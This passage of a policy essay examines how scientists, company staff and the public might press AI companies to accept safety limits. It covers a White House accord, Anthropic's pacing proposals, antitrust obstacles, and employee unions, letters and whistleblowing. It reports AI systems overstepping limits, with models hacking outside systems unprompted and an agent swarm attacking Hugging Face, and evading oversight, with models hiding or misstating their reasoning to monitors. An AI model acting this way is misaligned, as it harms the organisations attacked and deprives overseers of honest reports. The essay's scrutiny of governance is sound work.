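On the day of that promise, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The six were Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

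1. Internal controls should track what a model can do and how well it is aligned, meaning how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, both in training and after deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
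3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

The sentence about hacking is the closest the accord comes to a red line, and it overlaps with the Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks. Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

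The fourth layer may be the most useful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to dismiss such warnings if the safety staff and the auditors also reported to independent directors. But the directors answer to the company's owners, whereas the Venice framework would give the state a veto.

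The accord contains no penalties or new regulatory requirements. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Mutual policing works only if each company can see what the others are doing. Under the accord, auditors report their findings to the board of the company they audited, so competitors might learn very little from them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the arrangement. He also said that the companies are at stake if something goes wrong, which is true, but they would face that consequence only after the harm had occurred.

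Reactions varied even among participants. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who was not involved, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had promised them in their own safety frameworks and at the 2024 Seoul summit.

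The accord is still useful to outside scientists. Six companies have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, so a scientist can now ask each company who its auditor is and what the auditor may see. The signatories also wrote that it might make sense, over time, to turn the accord's steps into law.

### What Anthropic promised and what it asked of others

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei (2026) had gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, he called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody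 had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

Scientists had asked companies to slow down long before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Musk signed it. No leading company paused, and Musk launched xAI the same year. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong, so he thinks researchers could now put extra time to good use.

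Whether or not he is right about 2023, a company changed its mind when its own reading of the evidence changed. Neither of his two reasons for pacing was an appeal from scientists, though such appeals may have made the change more likely. The case for addressing companies needs some sign that they act quickly because outsiders ask, as well as proof that they can act quickly.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Frontier companies would first give outside evaluators lasting access to their staff and systems, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

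*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists these steps and notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. The proposed legal principles and Anthropic's own steps are easy to confuse because several of them overlap.

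| Subject | What Anthropic undertook itself | What it wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access | The same access at every frontier company |
| Using a new model to build better ones | A wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
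| Training | A delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, before pretraining its next model | A risk assessment before training, and official power to block it |
| Release | No general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve | Mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers, with power to block a release |
| Staff | Over 100 more technical staff moving to alignment, security and safeguards | No counterpart among the five principles |

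The last of the five principles comes closest to a red line. The law would set capability thresholds and block a company from training or deploying a model that reached one unless safety and security had improved to match. The 14-day wait is much looser, because Anthropic can still use its older models to improve the next ones during the wait, and use the new model for safety and security work.

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic said it would use the six-week delay to protect its models better against theft and to improve alignment. It also said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it might extend it. Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a lot when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

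A six-week delay by one company may do very little to postpone the danger, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay's effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only 2 to 3 days later, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep researching better methods during the delay, and a training run that starts in January can use whatever they learn in December.

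The waiting period does better in the same model. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate when AI would far surpass humans, and found that a 60-day wait postponed that by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

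All these figures come from one forecasting model, with wide uncertainty around each median, so the second set hardly counts as independent confirmation of the first. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, neither Anthropic's steps nor the waiting period he wants in law would add close to that much time.

Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. But Lifland's group would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an international agreement. It thinks learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. No promise from American companies can be sufficient if the work takes that long, though a slowdown among them could be if a year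 or two is enough. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had likened the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace at all.

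The essays only partly support the view that scientists should go to companies. Anthropic acted without waiting for a law and gave up some time in a close race. Investors don't seem to have minded, since its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the news. But Amodei turned to governments for anything that would bind Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic, the company most willing to slow down, is asking for roughly the kind of regulation that the Venice signatories wanted.

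### Why rivals may not be free to slow down together

Amodei could not simply agree with Altman on a slower pace. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. An agreement to hold back better products comes close to an agreement to limit output.

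A concern for safety is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because such competition would lead to poor and dangerous work, and the court rejected the argument. Companies have also been sued over a slowdown in technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

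The two-company example helps explain why an agreement to slow down is suspect under antitrust law. When both companies slow down, each scores 3 instead of 1. Part of that gain could come from a lower risk of disaster, and part from spending less on research while customers wait longer for better products. An outsider can't tell the two parts apart. Companies in a cartel also escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreeing not to compete, and antitrust law exists partly to prevent such agreements.

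In the September essay, Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks on safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Parekh reported that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours, and that Huang dissented.

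On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their claim that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. To win on this claim, they would have to show that the companies had an agreement, since companies may lawfully act alike if each decides for itself. Public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of an agreement. Private meetings followed by matching delays would be much stronger evidence, so the companies most serious about slowing down could face the greatest legal risk.

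A Justice Department waiver alone would not have prevented this lawsuit, because customers can sue on their own and claim three times their losses. Reliable protection would probably take an act of Congress. Trump's signature on the accord doesn't provide it. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had defended a price-fixing scheme by saying government officials had encouraged it. The accord is probably legally safer than a slowdown would be, because it deals with controls and audits, and courts usually weigh the benefits of a technical standard before condemning it.

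Some critics distrust the companies' motives for seeking an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", but they also suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime, so they don't oppose all contact between the companies. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could let today's leaders divide the market or set standards that newcomers can't afford to meet. This concern applies less to a narrow exemption limited to stated subjects, with officials present and minutes published.

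Antitrust law also limits what scientists can usefully ask for. They can ask each company separately to adopt the same red line, and a company that agrees on its own is fairly safe. If they ask all the companies to slow down together, the companies' lawyers may forbid it. Repeating Pugwash's private work with companies would be riskier still. Its members carried confidential assurances between rivals, and an intermediary who does that for competing companies can become part of an antitrust conspiracy.

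### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration in response to AI companies' push into their field, directly criticising the companies' conduct. According to *科技公司疑“截胡”人类成果 25位菲尔兹奖得主联名抗议* (2026), a report in the Chinese outlet Caixin, OpenAI had just announced that an internal model, working as 10,000 agents for 88 hours, had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a two-hundred-year-old question about the flow of fluids. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the declaration grew out of a week's discussion and that the matter had seemed too urgent for wider consultation.

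The signatories accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but they objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks for comparing models. Mathematicians value a famous problem largely because solving it has usually required new ideas, which others then simplify and teach. The solution is a proxy for understanding, so a company that aims only at solutions may produce them ever faster without adding much understanding.

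*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the business outlet Yicai (第一财经), also sets out the signatories' more specific complaints. They said companies had announced some results too hastily to write them up properly, draw out the new methods or cite earlier work, which raised serious questions about credit and plagiarism. They also said an AI system's ideas would come to nothing unless mathematicians developed them further. And they feared for students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems that a machine can now solve.

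The signatories criticized the companies but appealed to a much wider audience. They published the text online and invited others to sign, and within a week it had more than 7,000 signatures. A French version appeared in Le Monde. The Korean journalist Jeong Jong-o reports in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) that the signatories described the trouble in mathematics as part of a larger misalignment affecting other sciences and creative work, and called it an urgent matter for society as a whole.

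Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have answered formally. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in a personal capacity that the objections "will not age well". In his response, published in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed and that mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one person to absorb. The medallists also disagreed among themselves. Gowers explained his decision in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), which Tao also published on his own blog.

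The companies carried on after the declaration. The next day, the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reported in *陶哲轩、邓煜等菲奖得主联合抗议* (2026) that OpenAI was already trying its internal model on two more of the most famous open problems, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption on which much of theoretical computer science rested, and Anthropic posted its own refutation. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

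The declaration has so far had no visible effect on its main point, although its signatories were among the most eminent scientists and were speaking about their own subject. They were asking the companies to give up an impressive way of showing what their models can do, and they had little to withhold if the companies refused. OpenAI didn't need mathematicians to vouch that its Navier-Stokes result was correct, because it had published a computer-checked proof. But less than three months is a short time to judge a declaration, and the companies may yet change how they write up results and give credit. They might also respond differently to a warning about physical danger than to one about the health of a discipline.

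Amodei's second essay describes a kind of pressure that he believes works. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he writes, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. He also thinks that Anthropic's best practice is still far from adequate, and that the company's race for the lead encourages others to race. If Amodei is right about recruitment, though, a few researchers whom a company hopes to hire may influence it more than thousands of signatures from other people.

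## The view that researchers inside the companies hold the leverage

A company that listens to researchers it hopes to hire has even more reason to listen to those it already employs. It can ignore a petition from professors, but it still needs its own staff to train a frontier model. On this view, scientists who want a red line to hold should address it to the people who build and test the models.

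These inside researchers also work with models that nobody else has seen. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe debates at both companies in November. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests. According to the sources, some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources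 are anonymous and it is unclear how many colleagues agree with them, but an outside scientist could not have raised most of these concerns.

Researchers inside the companies clearly meet one of the four conditions behind Pugwash's work on the test ban, privileged expertise. They can also speak directly to the executives who control the technology. They are much weaker on independence, because the company they are addressing pays them. Their leverage depends on whether they are prepared to refuse the work, resign, or tell outsiders if the executives say no.

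### Refusing the work

One researcher who declines a task achieves little if a manager can give it to a colleague. Refusal works only when most of the people with a scarce skill refuse together, and each of them needs some assurance that the others will. They also have to know what their work is for. This is harder with a general-purpose model than with a bomb, because a researcher who improves the reasoning of Google's Gemini improves it for every customer, including an army.

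Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to win a formal right to refuse work. In May 2026 they asked the company to recognise two unions, mainly because of its military contracts. Fortune (2026) reported that the campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Talks with management went badly. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays a WIRED report that on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot.

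*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a collective agreement that lets staff withdraw on ethical grounds from projects such as technology for automated killing. Management replies that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays. It has a good legal argument, because when the committee imposes recognition on a British employer, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Even after winning a ballot, the staff would need Google's consent to a right of refusal, or a strike threat strong enough to obtain it.

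American antitrust law may allow researchers at rival companies to agree to refuse the same task, because it largely exempts workers who combine in their own interest. The companies could not safely agree to abandon the task themselves. The exemption weakens if employers join in, and no court seems to have considered a refusal over AI safety. Labour law is less helpful because it protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, and a company could argue that what it builds is for managers to decide.

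### Threatening to resign

A threat to resign works if the company believes it and expects the departures to do more harm than giving in. Both were true at OpenAI in November 2023. The board had dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they risked little by leaving. OpenAI would have had almost nobody left, and it reinstated Altman within five days of dismissing him.

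OpenAI's employees have shown more leverage than any other group of AI staff, but they used it to restore a chief executive, against a board whose duty was to OpenAI's charitable mission and not to its investors. Many also had money at stake, because the turmoil threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The episode is strong evidence that staff can force a company to act, but weak evidence that they would do so for a red line.

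Google's employees had come closer to that in 2018. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the staff changed their employer's conduct without stopping the programme. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

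The next test of this leverage came in 2026, when the Pentagon asked AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, keeping to its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse too. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted over 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same red lines.

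OpenAI and Google both signed. OpenAI's deal led to staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to staff and how much to customers. Google made no such concession, although about a thousand employees eventually signed a letter of protest. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why the tactics of 2018 failed this time. Layoffs had made staff less secure, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists where they used to organise. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms.

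Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to stop the company's Pentagon deal. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes sending DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract language and methods of oversight. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never answered him. Turner learned of the signing late one night from a chat group and left in June.

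Turner had placed most of his hope in Dean. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and others had signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. This red-line statement applied to the signatories themselves, so no government or company had to adopt it. Dean helped to run Gemini, and Turner thought Google would find it very hard to do without him. Over lunch Turner tried to persuade him to threaten to leave. Turner infers that Dean never made the threat, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least one binding limit, but this is a guess about private conversations. Dean left some months later, but Turner added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a longer version of his essay, saying that no public information connected the departure with the deal.

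Even if Dean left for that reason, he left after Google had signed. A resignation at that point gives a company little reason to reconsider unless others may follow. The researchers with the most leverage therefore have to threaten to resign before the company decides, while they can still hope that it will do the right thing without a threat.

Turner also complains that prominent outside scientists who had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines stayed publicly silent during the dispute. If they had named the contract and backed the people refusing to work on it, the protest might have been larger. Doing so would also have been a more specific use of a red-line statement than any appeal to governments so far.

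### Telling outsiders

Disclosure needs fewer people than a strike. One employee with good evidence may be enough, if someone outside the company can understand it and has the power to act on it. The employee also needs some protection, because the company may sue, dismiss or ruin them.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused, although he estimated that his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms.

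Kokotajlo was among the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" the following month. Six of them withheld their names, according to The Hill. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. Engadget lists the commitments they wanted from companies:

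- no retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns
- an anonymous route for reporting risks to the public and regulators
- a culture of open criticism
- no agreements that stop employees from speaking out about risks

These requests concern the right to speak about danger and do not cover what a company should do about it. Legislators have since enacted parts of them, or tried to.

| | California's frontier AI act | EU whistleblower directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
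|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| **Who gets protection** | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents | Workers, former workers, contractors and some others | Employees and contractors |
| **What they may report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | Breaches of law, security flaws, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
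| **To whom** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside with power to investigate | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases such as imminent danger | Federal regulators, Congress, or someone inside with power to investigate |

The California act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It forbids contracts that would prevent a protected report and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But its special protection does not cover a researcher who trains models and has no responsibility for risk. The state's general whistleblower law covers such a person only for reporting a suspected breach of the law, so a report of reckless but legal conduct may not be protected.

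The federal bill would cover many more people and would stop employers from making them sign their rights away. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The European directive works through national employment law, so it would be of doubtful help to someone employed in San Francisco. Neither the California act nor the federal bill would clearly protect an employee who goes to a journalist, as Mills's sources did.

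DeepMind's London staff work outside both the EU and California. British law overrides contract terms that would prevent certain disclosures in the public interest, but an objection to a lawful military contract may not qualify. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work for the United States and Israel. She made public an employment agreement that barred staff for life from disparaging DeepMind. Steinhorn writes that the company is now looking to amend the clause, including in existing contracts.

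OpenAI and Google both backed down over their rules on silence after one or two people exposed the rules. Such rules are embarrassing to defend, and a company loses little by dropping them. It would lose far more by giving up a valuable model, and neither case shows whether disclosure could make it do so.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest collective statement by researchers inside the companies, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It said that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. It asked the US government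 to support international work on methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They did not ask any company to slow down now, and they named no behaviour that must never be allowed. Their statement is therefore about pacing and is not strictly a red-line statement, though a government that wanted to stop companies at a red line would need many of the same tools.

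A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The count had passed 1,200 by the next day, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic signed, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. He also points out that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

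The signers were much more senior than one would guess from these percentages. They included Pachocki of OpenAI, who had already signed the Global Call, and his counterparts Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao at Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, also signed, as did Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive. On the day of publication, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI had officially endorsed the text.

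Although they have so much influence over the companies, the employees wrote to Washington, and they cite competitive pressure as the reason. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, adds that the companies want a neutral party to verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules. Antitrust law is another reason. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, listed it among the difficulties of coordinating a slowdown, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. But American companies may petition their government together, even for rules that would restrain competition. Writing to Washington also let employees avoid confronting their bosses.

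In his comment on the statement, Schulman said he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, "even before the USG gets involved". He also said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

Changing the two-company example shows why this could matter. Suppose both companies come to fear a disaster so much that racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down is worth only 2 points instead of 4, while the other scores stay the same. If B slows down, A now scores 3 by slowing down and 2 by racing. If B races, A still scores 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. A's better choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B slows down, A can expect 3*p* from slowing down and 2*p* + (1 − *p*),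 or *p* + 1, from racing, so slowing down is better when *p* is above one half. Hundreds of signatures from B's staff, including its chief scientist, could raise A's estimate of *p*, and a good way of verifying a slowdown would raise it further.

The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" had made much the same argument. The Pentagon's attempt to play the companies off against each other, it said, "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported. OpenAI and Google signed with the Pentagon anyway. It is little help for researchers to know that a rival's researchers agree with them if the rival's executives don't, or if those executives still score 4 by racing.

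Much of what Schulman suggested doesn't require a law. For example, companies could develop a shared measure of how much research AI is doing, and test ways to check each other's training runs without exposing secrets. Designing these tools carries less legal risk than using them to slow down together. Anthropic's later work with outside evaluators is a step toward this, though one company can't create the whole system alone.

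Nate Soares thinks the text understates the danger. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic by default. He objects to vague phrases such as "emerging risks", which a signatory can take to mean human extinction and a casual reader to mean hacking. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is soft but thinks it had to be to get so many important people to sign.

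The signers' main request has had little visible effect on policy. The accord that Trump and the companies signed two months later contains no mechanism for slowing anyone down. The signers had threatened nothing if Washington ignored them. Many probably saw no reason to, because they did not yet want a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option of pacing later, not a pause. *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore evidence of what inside researchers believe, but only indirect evidence of their leverage.

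### How independent can an employee be?

Sceptics may doubt that signing a petition alongside one's chief executive is dissent. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee of Anthropic or OpenAI who signed it was publicly agreeing with their employer. The companies might also welcome a request that makes somebody else responsible for slowing down.

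Supporters can reply that the signers weren't trying to dissent. A call for coordination is more useful with executives on the list, because they would have to carry it out, and employees can now hold Amodei and Pachocki to what they signed. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some people still saw a risk in signing. These replies are reasonable, but they defend the text as a statement by an industry. The letters on military contracts are a much better test of whether staff would oppose their employers, and Google's staff lost that dispute.

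A harder problem is that many inside researchers own shares that would lose value if their company stopped training frontier models. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November has made such holdings easier to price. Owning shares should make outsiders suspicious when staff say their company is safe, but it should also make a warning from staff more credible, since the person giving it has something to lose. A listing may also free some people to leave, because they can sell shares and live on the proceeds.

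Resignations create a subtler bias, because people who conclude that the work is too dangerous often leave, and the colleagues who remain are on average more comfortable with it. *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Some complained that leaders listened carefully, promised change and then did not act. One of the eight, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on making models more capable, left Anthropic after four months because he was frightened of the models it would train next. Coxon and Liguori are both on the July list of signatories, and by the end of October neither was still on a frontier AI company's research team.

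People who leave also lose access to new models, and their knowledge may be out of date within months. They still have a good understanding of how the company makes decisions and which questions it would rather avoid, which is valuable to a regulator or an auditor. Some former employees have founded independent auditing organisations for this reason. An auditor with access to the current model would be more useful, but the company decides whether to grant that access unless a law requires it.

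### How long the leverage might last

Researchers inside the companies have leverage partly because they are hard to replace, but their own work may make them easier to replace. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Writing code is only part of research, and people still choose most of the research directions. If AI systems learn to do the rest, a company could survive a strike or a wave of resignations that would have crippled it in 2023. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable.

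One reply is that automation would leave fewer people in charge of more work, so each of them would matter more. That seems weak to the extent that the company chooses those people. Disclosure should stay useful for longer than refusing to work, because people can disclose what they have seen even if the company no longer needs their labour. But it still requires people who understand what the systems are doing, and Mills's sources were already worried about models that hide their reasoning.

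If this leverage is temporary, researchers inside the companies would do well to use it to secure lasting safeguards. Turner ended his campaign convinced that society can't rely on ethically motivated people to stand firm, and that it needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. Staff could bargain for some of these while they are still hard to replace. A company would give up much less by admitting an outside auditor or supporting a whistleblower bill than by abandoning a model, so it might agree under less pressure. The auditor would also remain after the researchers who had demanded one had resigned or been replaced by a later model.

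## The view that the public, not experts or companies, should set the limits

Binding laws like those Turner wants need the support of legislators, who answer to voters. Some campaigners therefore think scientists should address the public. The scientists would explain in a statement what the companies are building and what could go wrong, and people who objected would press their governments to act.

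The case rests partly on who has the right to decide. A computer scientist may be able to estimate the chance that a system will escape human control. But two scientists who agree that the chance is 1 percent, and that the system would probably cure several diseases, can still disagree about whether to build it. Their training doesn't settle how much danger other people should accept in return for a cure. Nobody elected the signatories of the Beijing statement or the companies' executives to make that choice, and the executives profit if the system is built. When Amodei wrote in November that "legitimate democratic processes" must govern AI, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that nobody had voted for machines that replace people, and that nobody would.

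The rest of the case is that politicians can ignore a professor more safely than they can ignore a few million voters. The best evidence is the 1963 test ban, a treaty that admirers of Pugwash often cite.

### Milk teeth and the test ban

Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats much like calcium. In the 1950s it fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, children drank the milk, and the strontium settled in their growing bones and teeth. Milk teeth form mostly before birth and in the first year of life and fall out about six years later, so each tooth is a record of how much strontium-90 the child took in as a baby.

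In December 1958, a committee of scientists and other residents of St. Louis, Missouri, began asking families to mail in their children's baby teeth. The biologist Barry Commoner was among the committee's founders, and the physician Louise Reiss ran the survey in its first years. The committee collected about 320,000 teeth. Reiss published the first results in the journal Science in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 in the teeth rose as nuclear testing continued. Later results showed that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as those born in 1950.

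The survey measured exposure but didn't show that any child had fallen ill, and scientists disagreed about how dangerous such doses were. Commoner thought scientists should supply the facts and leave citizens to weigh them, so the committee did not campaign for a treaty. Others did, including some 50,000 American women who left their homes and jobs for a day on 1 November 1961 to demonstrate against the arms race. Many of them were worried about contaminated milk.

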